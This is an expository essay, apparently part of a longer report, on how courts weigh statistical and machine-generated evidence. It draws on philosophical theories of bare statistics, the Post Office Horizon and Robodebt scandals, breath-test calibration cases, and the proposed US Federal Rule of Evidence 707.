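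Participants were much more willing to find the company liable if the investigator added that the tracks had led him to believe a Blue bus killed the dog, although this told them nothing new about the bus. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) followed up Wells's work, with a computer program stating the conclusion instead. People accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, according to *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010), an undergraduate thesis on the effect. The reluctance to rely on a probability alone, which protected the bus company, might therefore not protect Pettit, because her flag states a conclusion, "undeclared income". An official might hesitate more if it read "99 of 100 similar claimants had undeclared income".

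Later experiments found smaller differences than Wells did. In an experiment by English and colleagues, 62% of participants expected a human judge to hold the company liable based on a witness's word, and 44% expected it based on the company's share of the buses.

English and colleagues mainly studied how people expect machines to treat such evidence. In six experiments, 2,664 Americans predicted what a human judge and a computer judge would decide. They consistently expected the computer to be more willing to find against the company. In the first four experiments, participants expected both judges to give more weight to a witness than to a base rate. In the fifth, which involved a taxi, they expected this only of the human. The sixth experiment suggested that pictures explained the difference. Participants who saw a cartoon of the computer judge expected it to prefer the witness, while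 those who read only text expected it to treat the two kinds of evidence alike.

These beliefs about machines suggest that many people would expect an automated court to rule against Joe where a human judge would hesitate, but they don't show how any real system weighs evidence.

### A causal link

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the reluctance to a missing causal link. Her argument has four steps:

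1. Jurors who declare a defendant guilty know that others will impose a penalty because of what they say.
2. It is unjust to impose a penalty if it is only by luck that the verdict is true, even when the defendant deserves the penalty. A jury that convicts on the toss of a coin acts unjustly even if the defendant is guilty.
3. To avoid depending on luck, jurors need evidence that guarantees the fact, which usually means that the fact caused the evidence, the evidence caused the fact, or something else caused both.
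4. A company's share of the buses has no such connection with the accident.

Thomson illustrates the links with a taxi that causes a crash in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why one of them crashed. Either fact would be evidence about this particular accident, unlike Red Cab's share of the town's taxis.

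Evidence needs a causal link to the party it is used against, whether or not it contains numbers. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, the figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Thomson notes that the evidence in Betty Smith's actual case contained no statistics, but it still lacked a causal link to Rapid Transit.

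Lying witnesses are a problem for this account. If a witness invents a story about a blue bus, the bus did not cause the testimony, but a court that sees no sign of the lie may reasonably rely on it. Thomson can reply that jurors only have to be sure enough that the link exists, which in a civil case means thinking it more likely than not. But a court would then accept a 70% chance that a witness's evidence is linked to the accident and reject an 80% chance that the company is responsible. An innocent company that loses because of a mistaken witness is no better off than one that loses because of its market share.

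### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues begin with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, but before hearing the result, the holder does not know that the ticket has lost. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand ticket who reads different winning numbers in a newspaper does seem to know it, even if the chance of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million probability of having won. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. The newspaper reader's belief is sensitive because, if the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers. The first holder's belief that the ticket lost would rest only on the odds, which are the same whichever ticket wins, so it would not be sensitive.

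The same test separates the two kinds of evidence about the bus. If another company's bus had caused the accident, a reasonably reliable witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned most of the buses.

Martin Smith objects that the sensitivity test sometimes gives the wrong result. A witness with a grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever happened, and still be telling the truth this time. Her evidence is insensitive, but a court that didn't know about the grudge could properly rely on it. If Joe stole the television on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without one, the evidence against him is sensitive, because the police would not have found him carrying a television if he hadn't stolen it. Convicting him on the basis of a 99% probability still seems wrong. If Joe is the one honest customer, the same evidence is insensitive, so the court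 would have to know whether he is guilty before it could apply the test. Enoch and colleagues accept that bad testimony can be insensitive, but reply that market shares are a problem because even good statistical evidence is usually insensitive.

They also doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children, either one that convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise denies that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy show that statistical evidence is legally insufficient.

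Instead, Enoch and colleagues justify the reluctance by its effect on behaviour, building on Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. The argument runs like this:

1. The law should give people a reason to obey it at the moment they decide what to do.
2. A threat of punishment does this only if the chance of punishment depends on their choice.
3. One person's choice to buy a ticket hardly changes the proportion of gatecrashers in a stadium.
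4. If courts convict on that proportion, someone who expects 98% of the crowd to be gatecrashers will be punished with or without a ticket, and might as well climb the fence.

This explains why sensitivity matters in practice. If the court would not have convicted him had he bought a ticket, its verdict is sensitive, and the threat of conviction gave him a reason to buy one. Likewise, if courts relied on market share, Blue Bus would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, and its smaller rival would be able to spend less on careful drivers.

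The argument about incentives does not cover every case, as Enoch and colleagues concede. Someone considering a murder that nobody else would commit knows that if they decide against it, there will be no crime and so no statistics about one. Evidence of a motive also exists before the decision, but courts admit it without much worry. And if greater accuracy outweighs the damage to incentives, the argument gives a court no reason to refuse the statistics.

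The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, safety, which roughly requires that a finding could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his and repeat their doubts about basing legal policy on theories of knowledge.

### Errors that need explaining

Martin Smith proposes that evidence can support a verdict only if an error would call for an explanation. If a witness testifies that the bus was blue and it was not, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps she lied, or another company had copied the logo. If the only evidence is that 90% of local buses are blue, one of the other 10% could have caused the accident, and that would need no further explanation. The evidence in Joe's case differs in the same way. A witness who wrongly accuses him must have had some reason, but one of the 100 people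 with televisions had to be the honest customer, so it would need no explanation if that was Joe.

Courts can apply this standard without knowing who is guilty, which makes it more practical than sensitivity. Smith would add it to the usual requirement of a high probability, so it would never make a conviction easier. He recognises that a witness's error can require an explanation and still be quite likely, because many things can distort memory.

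The proposal also helps with machine outputs that have measured error rates. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court held the car rental company Hertz responsible for a yellow truck with its logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Commentators often cite this as a verdict based on bare statistics. Smith disagrees, because if somebody else owned the truck, there would have to be an explanation for the logo. The logo is still more than a statistic when the percentage is known, just as a witness's evidence is still testimony after a psychologist has measured how often such witnesses are wrong.

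It is less clear why a court should care whether an error would need an explanation. Enoch and colleagues point out that the error harms an innocent defendant just as much either way. They also find the idea of "calling for explanation" too obscure to explain much else. Smith admits that he does not explain how his standard serves the purposes of the law. He presents it mainly as an interpretation of what courts already do, and even as an interpretation it faces difficult cases.

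### The case for relying on the number

Some scholars think courts are mistaken in their reluctance to find against someone on a high probability alone. If 100 people sue Blue Bus over separate accidents and the company caused 80 of them, a court that always finds against the company will be wrong 20 times, compared with 80 times if it always finds for the company. Shaviro argues in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that a court trying to avoid injustice should therefore favour the injured person, provided that a mistake against either side is equally bad.

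In criminal cases, a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Shaviro calculates that if it is 19 times as bad, courts should require 95% certainty. At exactly 95%, the expected harm from convicting is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, the same as the expected harm from acquitting, 0.95 × 1. On this view, the court should convict each of Nesson's prisoners, since 96% is above the threshold. Someone who rejects that result could demand a higher threshold, but that would also rule out many convictions based on eyewitnesses.

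Allen and Smiciklas deny that American law has any general aversion to statistics, and argue that even bare statistics can be enough for a verdict if they are reliable. But courts seldom get a figure as reliable as the ones in the invented cases. At the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of killing two babies, the jury heard that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring roughly 1 in 8,500, which assumes that a first cot death has no bearing on the risk of a second. *Statistics and law* (Dawid, 2008) reports that the judge told the jurors "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", but also that the figure might be part of the evidence. They convicted her by ten votes to two, and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003.

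Shaviro's calculation also takes the evidence as given, but the rules of proof affect what evidence people look for. If 99% were always enough, Pettit's office would have no reason to write to her, although a letter costs little and could settle the matter. This is a strong reason to refuse a demand based on the flag alone, but it is weaker when no better evidence is available. Betty Smith probably could not have found better evidence against Rapid Transit, and the court's refusal left her to bear the cost of the accident.

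A high success rate can also hide who bears the mistakes. The 1% of flags that are wrong may fall mostly on people who share a flat, because a flatmate's monthly rent looks like wages. If the check is repeated each year, the same few households could receive wrong demands repeatedly. A witness's mistakes are less likely to fall repeatedly on one group, although some do, as when witnesses are worse at recognising people of another race.

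### A DNA match and nothing else

Courts sometimes convict on little more than a probability. Police may search a database for DNA found at a crime scene and get a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. Smith cites cases from Tennessee, Ohio and California in which such a match was all or nearly all of the evidence, though other such prosecutions have ended in acquittals or successful appeals. In England, a second jury convicted Denis Adams at his retrial, although DNA was the only evidence the prosecution presented to link him to the crime, according to Times Higher Education.

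For Thomson, whether a match proves a case against one person depends on how many other people would match. She imagines a witness who saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. The defendant, Mullins, has all four features, a combination found in one man in ten million. In a world with a billion men, about 100 would fit the description, so on this evidence alone the chance that Mullins did it is 1%. If the killer and Mullins also both had a single eye in the middle of the forehead, and only one man in 100 billion had all five features, Mullins would almost certainly be the only man who fits. Evidence against a man of that description would then be evidence against him. A full DNA profile likewise fits almost no one else, whereas a blurred face could fit many people.

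Enoch and colleagues also accept DNA evidence. If the guilty person had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found that person's DNA at the scene. Relying on DNA does not weaken the incentive to obey the law either, because someone planning a crime cannot know that another person's DNA will turn up at the scene and match their own.

Smith's standard rules out a conviction on a database match alone, because two people could share a profile by chance, and that would need no explanation, whereas a contaminated sample would. He does not conclude that such convictions are illegitimate, and allows that the conflict between them and his standard could be a reason to reject the standard.

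It is a fairly good reason. The standard leads to the same result whether the chance of a coincidence is one in a million or one in a billion billion. At one in a billion billion, a mistake about whose DNA it is would almost certainly come from a relative, a mix-up or a fraud, and a court can investigate all three. Smith's caution is much more reasonable for a partial profile that several people in the country might share, and Thomson's arithmetic supports it.

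### A measurement, a match and a risk score

The table applies the theories to outputs with the same high success rate. The theories conflict on DNA but largely agree on a breath reading and on a risk score.

| Question | Breath reading | DNA or face match | Score for the risk of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system examine? | This driver's breath | A trace of the culprit and a sample or photograph of this person | This person's characteristics, in light of what similar people did |
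| Would the fact cause the output? (Thomson) | Yes, alcohol raises the reading | Yes, but anyone with the same features would also match | No, a future crime cannot cause a present score |
| Would the output have been different if the claim were false? (Enoch and colleagues) | Yes, if the machine works | Usually, if this person is the culprit, but not if they are an innocent lookalike | No, the score would be the same |
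| Would an error need explaining? (Smith) | Usually | A mix-up would, but a chance resemblance would not | No, some people with high scores never reoffend |

A breath reading has an error rate, but it differs from evidence such as a bus company's market share because it depends on what this driver drank. If it is badly wrong, there is a cause to look for, such as a faulty sensor or alcohol left in the mouth. The objection to bare statistics therefore hardly applies to breath readings, except those just above the legal limit. Every instrument varies a little from one test to the next, so a reading that close to the limit could be wrong with no fault to find, and its margin of error then matters in much the same way as the odds of a lottery.

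A match falls between the other two, since it concerns this person's own features but can be wrong because someone else shares them. The rarer the features, the closer a match comes to a measurement. A full DNA profile may therefore prove who left a stain, while a face match from a grainy video needs support from evidence other than appearance.

The objection is strongest against a risk score, which some American judges see at sentencing. Even if 99 of every 100 people with a certain score went on to reoffend, far more than any real tool achieves, the one who did not would have the same score. That person can correct a wrong age or a conviction that belongs to someone else, but cannot dispute what the others did. The score also gives a poor incentive, because someone whose age and record already guarantee a high score cannot lower it by behaving well. Enoch and colleagues' point about repeat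 offenders somewhat weakens this last criticism, since people who know that a record will count against them have a reason not to acquire one.

Some of the facts behind a risk score are better grounds for a decision than the score itself. If a defendant is drinking heavily and has been violent only when drunk, the drinking could help cause another assault, much as Red Cab's party could help cause the crash. A judge can examine that fact, and the defendant can respond to it by entering treatment. The score combines it with facts such as age or address, which may predict reoffending but give the defendant nothing to respond to.

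Pettit's flag combines all three kinds of output. The six payments of £400 are a measurement, and the link between the account and her name is a match. The classification of the money as wages is based on what other claimants with similar payments turned out to be doing. A single rate of 99% for the whole flag hides these differences. The bank's records can prove the amount, and a date of birth can help confirm whose account it is. But whether she owes £1,320 depends on the classification, and the office's only evidence for that is other people's cases.

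## Presuming the machine is right, and proving it

Even the simplest evidence against Ruth Pettit, the six payments of £400, comes from a computer. If she denies that two of them reached her account, someone has to show whether the bank's system recorded them correctly. In England this task falls first on the defendant, even in a fraud case, where the prosecution has to prove everything else. Courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it may not have been.

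Presuming that the machine is right is sensible for a bank's ledger. Banks find many errors themselves, customers complain about others, and trials would become far too long if an engineer had to vouch for every printout. The presumption is more dangerous when only the people relying on the output could produce evidence of a fault.

### Section 69 and its repeal

England had the opposite rule until 2000. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a criminal court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts stated in it only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault did not affect the document. The UK Government's consultation paper *Use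 of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the wording.

Judges did not make this requirement hard to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1992), the prosecution used a shop's till rolls to show that nobody had paid for the goods found with the defendant. The House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for the tills. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour wrong. The Lords still accepted the alcohol reading because the clock did not affect it.

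The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering wrong data, which the section did little to address. As networks spread, businesses were also finding it harder to certify documents from other people's computers. The section was inconsistent too, since it applied to a printout shown to the court but not to an expert's opinion based on the same printout. The Commission was content to rely on an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, are in working order.

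Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption took its place the following year. The presumption is rebuttable. According to the government's paper, if a defendant can show that the software "may not have been functioning correctly", the party relying on the evidence must then prove that the software was working.

That looks like a low bar, and the Commission's reasoning was respectable for its time. The comparison with mechanical instruments is its weakest part. Drivers notice a broken traffic light because it is usually dark or shows green in every direction, but a program can add up correctly for years and go wrong only after an unusual sequence of events, such as a lost connection in the middle of a payment. Not all such errors are obvious. If an accounting program wrongly reports that £5,000 is missing, people will naturally conclude that somebody took it.

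### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office relies on sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run local branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Over the next decade and a half, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, since English law allows private prosecutions.

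A typical case went like this:

1. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. The sub-postmaster or an auditor counted less.
2. The Post Office treated the difference as missing money and demanded it from the sub-postmaster. To keep trading, the sub-postmaster had to declare accounts that balanced, and some who could not pay declared cash they did not have. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft.
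3. At trial, the court presumed that Horizon had been working properly.
4. The sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault. Fujitsu kept records of known errors, but the Post Office did not disclose them.
5. With nothing to set against the figure on the screen, many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often so that the Post Office would drop the charge of theft.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, fought the theft charge. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Unlike most defendants, she had an expert witness, who repeatedly asked for Horizon's data and received only part of it. The prosecutor told the jury that if there had really been a computer problem, she would have been aware of it.

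Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that could make a discrepancy disappear from the branch's screen while it remained in the central records. In their note, they acknowledged that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The bug belonged to a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it does not explain her shortfall. But it contradicted the prosecutor's claim that faults were visible, and the defence did not know about it.

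The civil courts put a similar burden on Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he had no lawyer at the trial. In 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. The judge found it "inescapable" that Horizon was working properly and ordered him to pay. The Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

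Horizon's faults came to light largely because 555 claimants sued the Post Office together and could afford experts. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". Its bugs could make a branch's accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and Fujitsu staff could change the accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

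A system can be reliable on average and still produce many such cases. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and one balance in 10,000 shows a false shortfall, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year. An organisation that investigates shortfalls will investigate those branches.

### Whether the presumption was to blame

Governments have defended the presumption by arguing that the Post Office's failure to disclose known faults caused the convictions. English prosecutors already had a duty to give the defence anything that might undermine their case. If the Post Office had handed over Fujitsu's error records, a competent lawyer could have used them to rebut the presumption. *Hamilton* largely supports this account. The Court of Appeal based its decision on failures of investigation and disclosure. The presumption did not permit prosecutors to reverse the burden of proof,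 but the court said that the Post Office had in effect done so by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a certain loss.

The presumption that a system works also makes non-disclosure easier. A request for the system's error records can look like a fishing expedition, and the judge may ask the defendant for some reason to suspect a fault, when the best reason is often in those records. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have needed to look for its faults, or at least to call a witness whom the defence could ask about them.

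Section 69 probably would not have prevented the scandal. At Misra's trial, the Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer, who did not tell the jury about the bugs he knew of. Some earlier convictions involved Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish said in the House of Lords that the program was wrong and that there were fewer than 30 such cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One sub-postmistress, Patricia Owen, was found guilty of theft in 1998, when prosecutors still had to satisfy section 69. If her conviction rested on a faulty program, that requirement did not protect her.

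The more useful reform may therefore be to change what a party relying on a computer must disclose. In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists published a proposal they had prepared for the Ministry of Justice. The party would first have to disclose the system's known errors, its audits and how its managers controlled changes to it. If those records were missing or raised concerns, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. This would add little work for a well-run bank, which keeps such records anyway, but it would have caused serious difficulty for the Post Office.

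### Reform in Britain

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and whether there were enough experts to make a stricter rule workable. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection. It would leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records, giving as examples text messages, photographs, reports of what is on a mobile phone, and breathalyser readouts.

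Under this division, the reform would cover Pettit's flag but not a drunk driver's breath reading. That may be the right result, but the stated reason is poor. A breath machine measures a signal, such as how much infrared light the breath absorbs, and calculates an alcohol concentration from it, so it does more than record. If readings deserve an exemption, it is because the government approves the machines and the police test them. There is also an obvious practical motive, since courts handle very large numbers of driving offences and, according to the paper, computer evidence is common in them.

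The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the Lords debated Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill. Lord Beamish thought the consultation had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category. The speeches suggest that the minister intended to change the rules of criminal procedure rather than abolish the presumption. One peer asked her to extend the change to civil cases, such as Castleton's, and complained that the plan would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Baroness Kidron, who called the plan a "quick fix", accepted that reform is difficult because computers are now everywhere. She asked how a person could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

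The dispute about Capture had meanwhile reached the Court of Appeal. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had died, even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture users. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

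### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not depend on a software fault. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax data did not show, so the system divided a person's income for the period by the number of fortnights in it.

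Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, and declared her income correctly throughout. Her annual income was 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would use that average as her income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had declared none. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, she would appear to owe 13 × 500 = A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

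Averaging gives the right answer for somebody with the same income all year, so its errors fell mainly on people with casual or seasonal work. The mismatch that triggered each case could still have been a good lead. Before Robodebt, staff had often followed up such mismatches by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient a letter instead. If people did not reply, or could no longer find payslips that were sometimes several years old, the department treated that as proof of a debt, which it calculated from the average.

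The computer was working properly, so testing it would not have helped the benefit recipients. Someone who repeated the calculation by hand would have got the same result. The mistake was to treat an average as evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, pointed this out in several decisions in 2017. He held that the department had to prove the debt, rather than leave the recipient to disprove it. The department did not appeal, and it continued to use averages this way.

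The government conceded the point in court two years later. Deanna Amato had received a demand for about A$2,750, and the government had put her tax refund towards it. The demand was based on what this report calls a lead, not a ground. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand invalid, with the government's consent, because the information before the decision-maker could not support the conclusion that she owed the money.

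When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It also found that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

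### Breath tests and speed cameras

Courts convict drivers every day on a reading from a breath machine or speed camera, with little other evidence of how much they had drunk or how fast they were going, and few people think this scandalous. This practice conflicts with the view, which both scandals seem to support, that a machine's output cannot justify a legal decision by itself.

In England and Wales, it is an offence to drive with more than 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. The police usually begin with a handheld device at the roadside. A positive result lets them arrest the driver, but the evidence for a conviction normally comes from a larger machine at the police station, of a type the government has approved. The driver gives two samples and the court uses the lower one. The machine also tests itself on a gas with a known concentration of alcohol before and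 after the driver's samples, and the printout shows the results. If the machine misreads the gas, the prosecution can't safely rely on its reading of the driver's breath.

A driver can contest a breath machine's reading. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1987), the House of Lords held that a court may hear evidence about how little a driver had drunk if it could infer from that evidence that the machine was unreliable. Lord Griffiths thought that if Parliament wanted to make the reading unchallengeable, it would have to say so clearly.

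An English court cannot convict a driver of speeding solely on one witness's opinion that the car was going too fast, but it can convict on the record of an approved speed camera. Many fixed cameras measure speed by radar and also take two photographs half a second apart, so anyone can check the radar reading by counting evenly spaced lines on the road to see how far the car moved. A car travels 22 feet in half a second at 30 miles per hour, and 33 feet at 45.

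Radar can be badly wrong. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that a speed camera in Baltimore had recorded a car at 38 miles per hour while it was stopped at a red light. The images showed that the car had not moved. The reading would have been very hard to disprove if the camera had produced only a number.

| Question | Breath machine | Speed camera | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
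| Does the output measure the fact that matters in law? | Yes, the alcohol in the driver's breath | Yes, the car's speed, but not who drove it | No, a shortfall could be a theft, a mistake or a bug | No, it gives average income, not income in a given fortnight |
| Did an outside body approve the type of system for this use? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a check on the individual result? | A gas of known strength, before and after | Two timed photographs | A cash count, which could not distinguish a bug from a theft | Payslips, if the recipient still had them |
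| Who holds the evidence needed to challenge it? | Mostly the police, but the printout shows the self-tests | Mostly the police, but the driver can see the photographs | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Employers and the recipient |

The first row explains much of the difference. Parliament defined the drink-driving offence by a concentration of alcohol, so the court does not have to infer from the reading that the driver was drunk or dangerous. A camera's reading likewise settles the speed but not the identity of the driver, so British law separately requires the car's registered keeper to name whoever was driving. By contrast, inferring theft from a Horizon shortfall required the further premises that the figure was right and that the sub-postmaster was responsible for it.

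A legislature could make any output sufficient in this way, for instance by letting an office stop a benefit whenever a fraud score exceeds 80. The score would then prove the only fact the law required, just as a breath reading does. But the law itself would need a good reason to penalise people for a score. Drink-driving law has one, since drinking impairs driving and a driver can choose not to drink.

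A breath reading doesn't quite stand alone either, because it comes with the approval of the machine's model, the maintenance records, the self-tests and an officer's evidence about who blew into the machine. These make it much stronger evidence than a bare number, although none of them is independent evidence of how much the driver had drunk. Breath tests are consistent with the general claim only if facts about a machine's reliability count among the grounds for a decision. They refute the claim if it means that every output needs corroboration from a different source.

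### When calibration fails

A breath reading depends heavily on the work behind it, as thousands of drivers in New Jersey learned. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's supreme court held that results from its breath-testing machine, the Alcotest, were reliable enough for a conviction, after independent companies had examined the machine's source code, the instructions that programmers write. The court also required a software correction and ordered prosecutors to produce certain maintenance documents in each case.

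About every six months, a police coordinator recalibrated each machine with the vapour from a heated solution of alcohol and water. The concentration of alcohol in the vapour depends on the temperature, so a solution that is too warm or too cold gives the machine a false standard. The procedure therefore called for the coordinator to check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST standards. Prosecutors accused one coordinator, Sergeant Marc Dennis, of skipping this check and certifying that he had done it. He had calibrated machines in five counties, and those machines had produced results in more than 20,000 cases.

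*State v. Cassidy* (2018) decided whether those results were admissible. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty to drunk driving based on an Alcotest reading, then learned that it came from one of those machines. The state argued that the other steps in the procedure would have revealed a wrong temperature. A retired judge heard expert evidence for the supreme court and was not convinced. The court agreed that the state had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the machines were reliable without the thermometer check, and that it had failed to do so. It ruled the results inadmissible and set aside Cassidy's conviction, although she had died by then.

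Once a safeguard had failed, the uncertainty counted against the state, and nobody had to show that Cassidy's reading was wrong. Under the Post Office's approach, she would have had to prove that the solution was at the wrong temperature during a calibration she had never seen. The New Jersey rule has a drawback, because many of those drivers were no doubt over the limit. But the state controlled the machines and the records, and it could have avoided the problem by doing the check.

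*Cassidy* also shows the risk of relying on printouts. The drivers' results looked the same whether or not Dennis had used the thermometer, and the software had not malfunctioned. Even a driver with an excellent lawyer and complete documents would have found a signed certificate that the calibration was in order.

### Access to the source code

Sometimes the defence wants to examine the program itself. Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City and relied partly on TrueAllele, the DNA program that had given an inconclusive result in Oral Hillary's case. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable. The developer, Cybergenetics, regards the code as a trade secret. It offered to let an expert read the code under supervision, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would face heavy financial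 liability for any leak. Cybergenetics also said the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take roughly eight and a half years to review at ten lines an hour.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeal court ordered that the defence be given access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, which forbids the defence to reveal what it sees. The court told judges to consider whether expert evidence supports a rational basis for the request, how specific the request is, and whether the developer's intellectual property can be protected. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable. It reasoned that a published method can be sound while the program implementing it contains mistakes, and that a court cannot rule on the program without letting the defence look for them.

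Cybergenetics had a serious counterargument. Validation tests measure how well the program performs, whatever its code looks like, and hardly anyone learns how accurate a large program is by reading it. New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* although the defence had not seen the code. But reading the code can reveal things that tests miss. A defence expert who examined the code of another DNA program, developed by New York City's laboratory, found a function that left some of the data out of the calculation. The laboratory had not mentioned the function in its published validation work.

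Source code is less useful for systems that learn from data, such as facial recognition. Their results depend mostly on millions of numerical settings that no programmer wrote, so a lawyer could read all the code without learning why the system chose Osorio. In such cases, the defence would gain more from permission to run its own test images through the system. The sub-postmasters most needed Fujitsu's list of known errors, which an ordinary accountant could have understood.

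### The proposed American rule

American federal courts have no general presumption like England's, but their evidence rules leave a gap. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents the AI's output without an expert. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The hearsay rules do not fill the gap, because they exist to let the other side cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

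The committee's solution was to propose a new Rule 707. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) describes the version published for comment that year. The proposed rule applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the standards of Rule 702. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

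The committee voted eight to one to publish the proposal. National Law Review reports that the dissenter represented the Department of Justice, which believed Rule 702 already covered such evidence. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* notes that even the majority did not want publication to create "a presumption that the rule should be enacted".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commentators, including the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the committee should wait to see how AI developed. Most considered the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free markets and limited government, supported the rule's aim but argued that its text would probably encourage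 unreliable evidence. That fear is understandable, since a rule that sets conditions for using AI evidence without an expert could encourage lawyers to do without one.

Commentators also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Some thought so, while others argued that good validation tests could establish reliability without one. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 and took a position between the two. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The party offering the output must show that it:

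- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A party ordinarily proves that machine evidence is reliable through an expert who can explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that find a low rate of error. The other side must also get reasonable notice.

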